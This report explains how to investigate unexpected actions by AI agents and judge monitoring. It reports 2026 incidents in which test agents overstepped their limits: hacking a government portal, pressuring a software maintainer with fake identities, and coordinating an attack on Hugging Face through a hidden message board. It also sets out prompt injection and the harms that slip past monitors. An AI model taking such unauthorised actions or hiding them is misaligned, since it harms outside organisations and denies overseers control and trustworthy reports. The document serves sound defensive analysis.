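A fuller trace that included the clerk's request, the invoice text and the tools' results would rule out some of these. The patterns in the table are inferred from how each cause works, not from counts of investigated cases.

| Cause | What the trace tends to show | Further evidence for it |
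|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | An ordinary request, then outside content containing an order, then an action that follows the order | The action stops when the office removes the order and repeats the run |
| Malicious or altered tool | An ordinary request and ordinary documents, then a strange tool description or result | The server changed shortly before the first deviation, and other agents that use it deviate too |
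| Misuse by an authorised user | A request for the action itself, which the agent carries out directly | The user had no business reason, or has made similar requests to other agents |
| Overreach | An ordinary request, often an obstacle, then other routes to the same goal | Nothing the agent read told it to act this way, and removing the obstacle makes the action rarer |
| Legitimate change | A new action that starts at a definite time and recurs in a regular form | Somebody with authority approved the change beforehand |

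An altered mail tool could leave even less evidence in the trace. If it secretly added a recipient, the gateway would log a normal call to a normal address, and the extra recipient would appear only in the mail provider's log.

### What each piece of evidence can settle

The clerk's request is usually the easiest evidence to check. If the clerk asked for the email, overreach and planted instructions are unlikely, and the office must then check whether the clerk was entitled to ask. But somebody else may have made the request from the clerk's account. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine about the incidents of 2026 recommends making actions easier to attribute by giving every agent a separate identity and a named owner, and by recording the permissions in force at the time of each action.

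The content that the agent read just before the deviation can reveal a planted instruction. Finding the new address there isn't enough, because in the overreach story the address is also in the supplier's email. Investigators need to check whether the text tells the agent to use it. They may also need to search earlier runs, since an agent that keeps notes between sessions may have read the instruction weeks before. Infosecurity Magazine suggests recording where each input came from, when the agent retrieved it and whether it entered the agent's memory. Without such a record, investigators can't reliably establish what influenced an agent, even though they can reconstruct what it did.

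Version history can link a deviation to an update, but a poisoned update and an ordinary one both produce a new version number. An approval record can help tell them apart if the reviewer saw what had changed. An unchanged version number doesn't rule out compromise either, since the server behind the tool can change without it.

A repeat run without the suspect component works like the matched runs used to test skills before deployment. The office would process the invoice again with a fake mail service, once with the suspicious line and once without it. Here too, a single pair of runs is weak evidence. If the line had no effect and the agent sent the email in 70% of runs, three runs in a row without an email would happen only about 3% of the time (0.3³). A rarer action would require more repeats.

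Comparing many agents can help identify which shared component caused a deviation. Suppose the company has 40 agents on the same model, and 12 of them use the updated supplier server. If only those 12 start writing to new addresses, the server is the likely source. If all 40 do, the model is more likely. Neither result shows that the change is harmless, because a malicious release spreads through the same channels as an approved one. An attacker can also get a planted instruction to many agents by sending them all the same invoice.

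For the Northgate email, the administrator could check the change records and the clerk's request within minutes, then search the invoice and the tools' results for the address. Rerunning the agent makes sense only if these checks leave more than one explanation. The office should hold further mail to Northgate in the meantime, since a short delay would do little harm if Northgate turns out to be the accountant.

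### How often do models overreach without an attacker?

Choosing a broader tool than the task needs is weak evidence of an attack, because models often do it unprompted. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark for this behaviour, tested ten models on email, online shopping and file management. Each domain has 20 skills and between 56 and 62 tools, arranged in five levels of privilege. The lowest level allows only observation, such as counting messages, and the highest allows bulk or administrative operations.

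The benchmark has two tasks:

1. The model reads a request and short descriptions of the 20 skills, then picks one. The correct answer is the lowest-level skill that can do the job. There are 600 requests.
2. The model receives a skill's full instructions and a list of every tool in the domain, then writes the tool calls it would make. The correct answer is the smallest set of low-level tools that does the job within the skill's limits. There are 1,543 requests.

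None of the requests contains an attack. The broader options are more convenient. For example, a model can count unread emails with `count_in_folder`, which requires a folder and an account, or with the much more powerful `inbox_summary`, which requires no arguments.

In the first task, models chose a skill with too much privilege for 30.5% to 52.7% of requests. In the second, they listed at least one tool outside the reference set for 43.8% to 61.2% of requests. The results depended heavily on how the request was worded. The table gives the lowest and highest fail rates among the ten models, counting empty or unreadable answers as failures.

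| Task | Kind of request | Fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a skill | The necessary authority is fairly explicit | 3.3–16.7% |
| Choose a skill | The phrasing suggests comprehensive control | 17.5–40.8% |
| Choose a skill | The verb has several meanings | 33.3–61.9% |
| Choose a skill | The wording implies too broad a scope | 75.3–87.3% |
| Choose tools | The necessary tools are straightforward | 4.5–50.9% |
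| Choose tools | The request mentions several targets | 12.2–68.0% |
| Choose tools | The request is close to the skill's stated limit | 71.1–96.0% |
| Choose tools | A broader tool requires fewer arguments | 75.0–97.8% |

Li and colleagues argue that vague wording and a preference for convenience are normal in real requests. That is surely true to some extent, but they don't measure how common each kind of request is, so the overall rates partly reflect the mix of requests they chose.

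The empty answers matter most for GPT-5.5. Its fail rate in the first task was 51.2%, but about 21 percentage points of this came from answers with no usable choice, based on the results for the three domains. When it did name a skill, that skill had too much privilege about 38% of the time, close to the 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, the model with the lowest fail rate in that task.

The design also makes overreach easier to find than it would be in practice. The researchers wanted to see what models do by default, so the first task never asks for the least privileged skill, and choosing a more privileged one is hardly a fault. In the second task, any tool outside the reference set counts as excess privilege, even if it only reads a folder list, so the score doesn't show how often a model broke a limit in the skill's instructions. The models also only wrote down tool calls, and none of the calls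 ran.

The reference answers for online shopping look doubtful. No model matched them exactly on more than 2.2% of requests in the second task, compared with 29.6% to 55.0% for email. Li and colleagues think the overlapping tools make the minimum hard to identify, but the low scores could also mean the reference sets are too strict. Two of the researchers checked 200 answers across both tasks and agreed with each other on 193, but the paper doesn't report what share they found correct.

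Li and colleagues conclude that models always err towards more privilege. This is partly a result of their scoring, which doesn't count an answer with too little privilege as a failure. The remaining percentages imply that between 17% and 29% of the answers in the second task had too little privilege. This is closer to the mix of excess and missing privileges that Yan and colleagues found.

Even if FORTIS overstates the problem, it is a good reason not to treat every use of an unnecessary tool as a sign of compromise. Suppose a hijacked agent uses an unnecessary tool in 90% of runs and an ordinary agent does so in 45%. Seeing an agent use one would only double the odds that it has been hijacked. Seeing it use an address that appears only in a planted instruction would be far stronger evidence.

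### What revealed the incidents of 2026

FORTIS covers a model's choices among the tools it has been offered. In several incidents in 2026, agents went further and acted against outside organisations while trying to complete a test. These incidents went unnoticed for between a few days and almost two months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was the quickest to notice. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of traffic. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped all the runs and isolated the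 machines.

That hour doesn't include the time before the alert. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, so up to three days passed before anyone noticed. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It is now introducing one that can flag or block actions outside the task's scope.

A review of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

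AISI attributes the actions to the agents' persistence in trying to solve the challenge, which makes this overreach. The assignment was partly at fault. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. But agents also overreached in runs where they had the instructions they needed. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports Anthropic's response that the prompts set no specific restrictions on how to use the internet, which AISI also acknowledges. The task did not call for deceiving strangers, but an explicit rule would have made the deviation easier to define and possibly less likely.

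The runs also show how causes can combine. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these messages. A reviewer who saw only a later agent's trace might reasonably have diagnosed a planted instruction, although it came from another agent working on the same challenge.

The intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal went unnoticed for much longer. In June, OpenAI asked an internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it gained unauthorised access to a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the access and for the company's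 response. Using Australian dates, under which the access on 18 June in the United States fell early on 19 June, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this timeline:

| Event | Date | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains access | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
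| Services Australia's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |

OpenAI found this deviation through a review of billions of earlier runs, not through an alarm. It began the review after the intrusion at Hugging Face in July. Services Australia hadn't noticed the deviation either, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it spent the four weeks between its discovery and the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent the email to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for more than a day.

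At the time, the trace would probably have pointed to overreach. The agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency before it turned to the Medicare service. Its later actions still served the original question, and none of the published accounts mentions an outside attacker. A monitor could have raised an alert at the first attempt to get past an access control, without knowing the cause. By OpenAI's own assessment, its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called staff to review it.

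Early descriptions of the activity were also unreliable. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved (reproduced at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the agents' activity at three other agencies "entirely normal" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). According to OpenAI's later statement, its agents had tried unsuccessfully to bypass access controls at one of these agencies, and it was unclear whether the information they retrieved from another should have been accessible. A label of "harmless" should therefore be provisional until somebody has read the full trace.

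The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, happened during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations in July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI connected its own agents to it on 20 July. The software developer Simon Willison summarises OpenAI's talk about the incident in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

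According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, more than three weeks before the company made the connection, and OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI then commissioned an independent review from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the review covered only 7 to 13 July, so it couldn't assess what happened to the June alert.

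Hugging Face and OpenAI both attribute the incident to overreach. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI said that its models were trying to solve the evaluation problem. Yet OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Both descriptions can be true, because the evaluation was meant to measure the models' skill, but the agents looked for answers that would let them pass.

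About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, but they were not 700 independent cases, because they had been exchanging messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. An investigator would have to read what they sent each other before blaming the attack on a shared fault in the model alone.

All three incidents involved models with reduced safeguards in tests, so they don't show how often deployed agents overreach. But OpenAI's wider review is some evidence that most unusual-looking activity is harmless. The company notified dozens of organisations whose websites its models may have affected, but said that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research, such as reading public web pages (Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*).

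### Could routine monitoring have caught them?

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR scores each for overreach and for deception, meaning the steps the agent took to hide what it did. Both were present in 25. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 if developers applied it.

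This conclusion is partly circular. METR could include only incidents that somebody had found, so an agent that successfully erased its traces would not be in the collection. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or catch.

The sources are also uneven. Of the 44 incidents, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, which METR picked as the most interesting after a quick review of its cheating cases, including more than 100 successful ones. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Three came from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes as well as how its models behave. The model Claude Opus 4.7 placed each incident on the scale within its severity tier, including seven from its own system card.

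METR collects only deliberate actions against the user's wishes, so its counts can't be used to compare how often overreach occurs with how often planted instructions, altered tools or misuse do. They do support keeping complete logs outside the agent's control. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber advises firms to check outcomes against system-level logs and never to rely on an agent's own account. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, adds that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this".

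## How many alarms are false, and which harmful actions raise none?

If attacks are rare, nearly all of a monitor's alarms will be false, even if the monitor does well in tests. If one run in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that matched Agent-Sentry's published figures would block about 520 harmless runs for every attack it stopped. Some harmful actions raise no alarm because they fit both the agent's declared capabilities and its baseline behaviour, or because they happen where nothing records them.

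### Precision when attacks are rare

Whoever answers a monitor's alarms needs to know its precision, the share of flagged runs that are harmful. If b is the share of all runs that are harmful, R the share of harmful runs that the detector catches and F the false-positive rate, the precision is

```
P = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)
```

In *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applies this formula to computer intrusions and concludes that false alarms are the limiting factor in a detector's performance. Axelsson illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

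Agent-Sentry, which learns where an agent's arguments normally come from, blocked 94.3% of injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs on the smaller of its two test sets, so R is 0.943 and F is 0.049. If a company's agents completed 100,000 runs, and in ten of them the agent would obey an attacker's instruction, Agent-Sentry would stop about nine of the ten attacks and block about 4,900 harmless runs. Only 0.2% of the runs it blocked would be attacks. The other rows show the results for more attacks or a lower false-positive rate.

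| Attacks per 100,000 runs | False-positive rate | Attacks stopped | Harmless runs blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 9 | 4,900 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 943 | 4,851 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 943 | 99 | 91% |

Catching more attacks would hardly improve precision, which would still be 0.2% if the detector stopped all ten. For half the interventions to be correct at one attack in 10,000, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. The usual tests are too small to demonstrate that. The smaller test set has 126 harmless runs, so even a detector that flagged none of them could have a true false-positive rate of 2.3%. Showing a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless runs with no false alarms.

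The assumed share of attacks matters just as much. *StepShield* (2026) reports a precision of about 60% for a monitor that uses a language model as judge, and describes this as a result at realistic base rates, but 8.1% of the runs in its test set were rogue. The judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the others, rates similar to Agent-Sentry's. If one run in 10,000 were rogue, those rates would give a precision of 0.17%. A rule-based guard in the same test had a precision of 8.9%, barely above the 8.1% it would get by flagging every run.

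### Results on runs the detector hadn't seen

Even the 0.2% is probably too favourable to Agent-Sentry, because Sequeira and Iqbal got the figures of 94.3% and 95.1% by testing on the same runs they had used to fit the rules and the list of known values. They did this to compare it fairly with two rival programs, whose policies also covered the whole benchmark. The paper reports results for unseen runs separately, and the last column here is calculated from those.

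| First step of Agent-Sentry | Learned from | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten tests | The tested runs | 94.3% | 95.1% | 0.19% |
| Handwritten tests | Other runs in the same set | 93.2% | 87.1% | 0.07% |
| Handwritten tests | The larger, generated set | 95.0% | 79.1% | 0.05% |
| Machine-learning classifier | Mostly other runs in the same set | 91.2% | 69.1% | 0.03% |
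| Machine-learning classifier | The larger, generated set | 90.9% | 64.4% | 0.03% |

The share of attacks blocked barely changes, but the share of harmless runs blocked rises from 5% to as much as 36%, partly because of how users phrase their requests. In the smaller set, a typical request is to pay the bill in a certain file, so the agent has to take the account number from outside content, as it would in an attack. Most requests in the larger set include at least one sensitive value. An office whose clerks write short requests could therefore get many more false blocks than one whose clerks type in the account number.

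### Correct alarms about harmless behaviour

Many false alarms correctly report unusual activity that turns out to be legitimate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a security operations centre, where analysts watch an organisation's systems for attacks. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% corresponded to real attacks, which would be between two and 13 a day, and 27% to failed attempts. Another 49% correctly detected activity that had a business reason.

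Agents seem likely to depart from their tasks often without causing harm. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveys 39 papers and reports that agents took harmless actions outside their task at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. If 17.1% of runs were affected and one run in 10,000 were an attack, only 0.06% of the alarms from a monitor that perfectly detected departures from the task would be attacks. Better detection can't solve this, so the office needs quicker ways to explain deviations, such as a searchable record of approved changes.

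The choice of harmless runs in a test strongly affects the result. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes "hard negatives", harmless runs that are hard to distinguish from attacks, and three of the detectors it tested flagged these more often than ordinary harmless runs. One of the three had a fairly high AUROC of 0.879, but when attacks made up 2% of runs, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When attacks made up 0.1% of runs, its precision (the share of alerts that were true) was 0.4%. Only one detector in the main comparison, a text classifier, had a precision above 50% at the 2% rate.

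### Combining, ranking and holding alerts

A team can act only when two checks both flag a run. Suppose a second check catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless runs. If its errors are independent of Agent-Sentry's, the combined false-positive rate is about 0.25%. With one attack in 10,000 runs, precision rises from 0.2% to 3.3%, but the share of attacks caught falls from 94% to 85%.

In practice, the errors often overlap. An invoice from a new supplier, for example, names a recipient who isn't in the baseline and contains an account number from an untrusted source. If the second check also flagged half of the actions behind Agent-Sentry's false alarms, precision would be only about 0.35%.

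Alternatively, the team can rank runs by how suspicious they look and read as many as it has time for, as Naagarajan and Streif recommend for their own monitor. The useful score is then the share of attacks that reviewers find within a fixed workload. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports such a score for conventional computer security. Its pipeline merges the output of several detectors, and Google's Gemini model sorts the alerts under a policy that fixes in advance which ones it may close. In three simulated environments, the pipeline kept 61% of the attacks at a manageable 5.8 false positives a day. It kept 57% in three new environments, so it lost about four attacks in ten in both sets.

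A third possibility is to intervene only when the harm would be severe. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies to address this. With 520 wrong blocks for every right one, blocking is worthwhile only if an attack does more than 520 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked run.

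For the invoice agent, releasing a wrongly blocked payment might cost £5 of a clerk's time. At 520 false alarms for each attack stopped, that comes to £2,600, which is worth paying to prevent a fraudulent payment of £9,000 but not an unnecessary look at a supplier's address. The office could hold payments to new accounts and only log unusual reads. However, this calculation depends on the clerk still recognising the fraudulent payment after releasing 520 legitimate ones, which seems optimistic.

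### How test design inflates the scores

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) shows how much a detector's score depends on the way researchers divide their data. The main dataset has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, based on 80 tasks. In the attacked sessions, somebody altered the arguments sent to a tool, the results it returned, or both. The detector reads a session after it ends, so it can help an investigation but can't stop a call.

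Splitting the sessions at random can put the same task in both the training and the test data, so a detector can score well by memorizing which tools go with which task. Zavrak compared a random split with one that kept all of a task's sessions in either the training or the test data. The table gives one detector's AUROC under each split.

| What the detector reads | Random split | Tasks kept apart |
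|---|---|---|
| Tool names, a hash of the arguments, response length | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of the arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

A detector without access to the text scored well under the random split but was only moderately better than guessing on new tasks. This matters to organisations that keep arguments out of their logs for privacy, and it is a reason to be wary of simple baselines like the list of tool pairs built earlier for the invoice agent.

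The best result on this dataset came from XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. It caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of harmless ones. At those rates, about 99% of the flagged sessions in the dataset are attacks, because 86% of all its sessions are. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, 0.13% of flagged sessions would be attacks.

Keeping tasks separate between the training and test data doesn't show how a detector would handle a new kind of attack, because both sets contain the same kinds of manipulation. All the attacks also involved one model, glm-4-flash, whereas the harmless sessions came from eight. A detector that reads text may therefore have learned that model's style, and Zavrak could not rule this out.

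One detector caught 87% of the attacks that altered both arguments and results, but only 21 of the 57 (37%) that altered arguments alone. An attack of the second kind may change only a file path or account number, which barely alters the text. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the same method caught 64% of attacks and flagged 26% of harmless sessions.

Scores can also fall sharply between two editions of the same benchmark. *HIDBench* (2026) tests language models as intrusion detectors on data from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. On one series of data, the models' average precision fell from 0.839 for the earlier exercise to 0.237 for the later one. On another series, it fell from 0.781 to 0.071.

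### Where the 66.7% comes from

Zavrak cites a false-positive rate of 66.7% from an earlier project, Del Rosario's *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026). Del Rosario trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on security data, about 90% of which concerned attacks, and then used it to label 30 traces. The false-positive rate is based on the 15 traces that were harmless.

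| True nature of the trace | Labelled benign | Labelled suspicious | Labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Malicious | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Ten of 15 is a false-alarm rate of 66.7%, with a 95% interval of about 38% to 88%. If "suspicious" also counts as an alarm, the rate is 100%, because the model labelled no trace benign. It applied the label "malicious" slightly more often to harmless traces than to malicious ones, so this test provides no evidence that it could tell them apart.

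The harmless workflows that the model flagged were very ordinary. It classified querying a database, producing a PDF and emailing the report as "data exfiltration", and a routine software build as "privilege escalation". Del Rosario blames the shortage of harmless examples in the training data, which seems right. The model answered 74% of multiple-choice security questions correctly, so knowing about attacks evidently didn't help it recognise normal work. The 66.7% is a reason to be wary of unbalanced training data, but it isn't an estimate of how often trace monitors in general raise false alarms.

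### False alarms on company computers

Provenance-based intrusion detection records which program opened which file or contacted which host, learns the usual pattern and flags departures from it. A system-level monitor for agents would work similarly, but companies have used this kind of detection on their computers for longer. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five such systems on data from users of two commercial security services.

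The researchers trained five systems on one day of activity from a computer whose activity changed daily, then tested them on the following week. With no attack in progress, three of the systems had false-positive rates above 23%, while Kairos stayed below 12% and Orthrus below 1%. A longer training period might have helped, but the researchers picked this computer because programs with new names and addresses appeared on it every day. They found three causes of false alarms. The last column of the table gives an invented equivalent for the invoice agent.

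| Cause | What happened on the computer | Equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse activity, present in the training data but rare | A Windows process ran over 2,000 scripts to collect hardware details | Opening the quarterly statements |
| Unknown activity, absent from the training data | The user downloaded many images during an online meeting | Using a supplier's new web portal |
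| Semantic change, a familiar action with new details | File names, command arguments and IP addresses changed | Reading an invoice with a new file name |

Sparse activity caused about half the false alarms in two of the systems. A longer learning period should reduce these alarms, and a monitor can be designed to ignore meaningless differences in names. Unknown activity is harder to handle, because people will always find new legitimate things to do.

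Orthrus has a low false-alarm rate, but it flagged only nine of 31,729 malicious items when Xiao and colleagues tested the systems on a real attack that used cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency. Nodlink flagged 86% of the malicious items it examined but also raised nearly 40,000 false alarms, many of them for repeated runs of the same program. Counting each program, file or address once leaves 321 false alarms and 112 true ones. Nodlink's precision is 41% when every alarm is counted and 26% when repeats are removed, so two monitors are comparable only if their alarms are counted in the same way.

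The researchers reduced the workload by grouping similar processes and treating the frequent groups as false alarms, which cut Nodlink's false-positive rate from about 25% to about 10%. An analyst could also read one process per group, which cut the work by about two thirds. But some attacks are frequent too. The mining attack ran the same few programs thousands of times, so a rule that dismisses frequent processes might have missed it. Xiao and colleagues leave how to discard false alarms without losing attacks to future research.

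### Testing again and again

Even when each test has a low false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm can be high over a month of tests. Testing five features of an agent every day for 30 days means 150 tests. If the tests are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 78%.

False alarms also accumulate within a single run. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's calls for leaks, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call. If the flags were independent, about 69% of runs would contain at least one. The actual share was 59%, because flags cluster in the same runs. Of the flagged calls, 24% were real leaks. These rates may be tolerable if each flag sends one call to a reviewer. If a flag stops the whole agent, the office needs a stricter threshold, chosen according to how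 many runs it would halt.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured how daily testing affects five methods for detecting drift. Drift here means a statistical change in incoming data, not a gap between a tool and its interface. Singh used census records about income instead of agent logs. Each simulated day, the methods compared a random batch of these records with the full set, so every alarm was false.

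The Population Stability Index (PSI), which is common in industry, divides a feature's values into ten bins and compares the share in each bin with the reference. It was extremely sensitive to the size of the batch:

| Records per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

Small samples fill the bins unevenly. With ten bins and n records, chance alone produces an index of roughly 9/n for each feature, or 0.18 for 50 records. The alarm threshold was 0.2 and there were 14 features, so at least one feature nearly always crossed it. An agent with 50 runs a day could have the same problem. Its owner could test a five-day week of runs together, but would then learn of a real change several days later.

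A test that raises few false alarms can also miss real changes. A method called MMD raised almost no false alarms, but it detected almost none of the changes that Singh introduced. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test did best, with an average of less than half a day of false alarms per month and a detection rate of up to 90% for the largest change.

According to the abstract, a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter to allow for the number of tests, reduced false alarms, but the results with and without it are identical in the paper's tables. Without a correction, fourteen separate tests at 5% should have produced a false alarm on about half the days, far more than the KS test did. The version reported as uncorrected may therefore have already included a correction. The study is better evidence about batch size than about the value of the correction.

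### Harm that raises no alarm

Reducing false alarms does nothing for harmful actions that look normal or leave no record. Here are some examples for the invoice agent.

| Harm | Why the monitor stays silent | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts a payment for a forged invoice | It uses declared calls in the usual order | A phone call to the supplier |
| A hidden instruction makes the agent summarise an email falsely | It calls no tool that changes anything | Reading the original email |
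| The supplier database sends each query to a stranger | The copying happens on a remote server | The server's own network records |
| A script uploads files only at the end of the year | The script hasn't reached that step | Reading the code |
| The agent sends a little more mail every week | Each new baseline includes the increase | Comparison with the original baseline |
| The agent leaves half the invoices unprocessed | It does nothing outside its declaration | Counting the finished work |
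| The agent reads salary files under a declaration that covers all files | The declaration permits it | A narrower declaration |

The forged invoice is the most troubling, because better logs wouldn't help. The office wants the agent to read invoices and draft payments, and the record of a fraudulent payment can match that of an honest one in everything except whether the invoice is true. An adversary who knows the baseline may also imitate it. The false summary produces no call to check, and Sequeira and Iqbal exclude such attacks from Agent-Sentry's scope.

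A tool can have effects that are missing from the record even if its schema and version never change, and one sandbox run covers only some of a script's paths. When a rare path runs, a baseline may well flag it. But the alert will look like those for other rare work, such as the quarterly statements, and the clerks have probably learned to dismiss such alerts.

The monitor's rules can change slowly, just as its baseline can. Security staff often write exclusions, which stop a rule from alerting on activity they consider legitimate, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that these accumulate and persist. Too many false alarms can therefore cause missed attacks. Suppose the office gets tired of alerts about new suppliers and excludes all mail that sends an invoice to an unfamiliar address. The theft of an invoice will then raise no alarm.

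In a real case studied by Xiao and colleagues, the training data already contained an attack, because somebody had been stealing information from the computer before any detector was installed. Nodlink still flagged 95% of the malicious processes, because they were rare compared with normal activity. The other four systems ranked malicious items little better than chance. Contaminated training data can't be the whole explanation, since those four also did poorly after training on clean data from a test machine.

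An agent that does too little is easy to overlook because every recorded action conforms. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service tests, agents mostly failed by giving up, and only 66 of the 596 failed runs contained an action that put the goal out of reach. For failures without any tool error, their monitor's AUROC was only 0.624. Asking another language model whether the agent had succeeded didn't help, because it labelled 99% of all runs failures.

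A declaration can also be so broad that the monitor catches nothing. If the declaration covers every tool, file and host, O − D is always empty and the false-positive rate is zero. Developers have a reason to broaden the declaration, since each addition removes a source of alarms. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey relied on an honest policy author and that none dealt with mistakes in writing the policy. An office can easily test whether a declaration is too broad by writing down a few actions it would never accept, such as sending the supplier list to a stranger, and checking whether the declaration forbids them.
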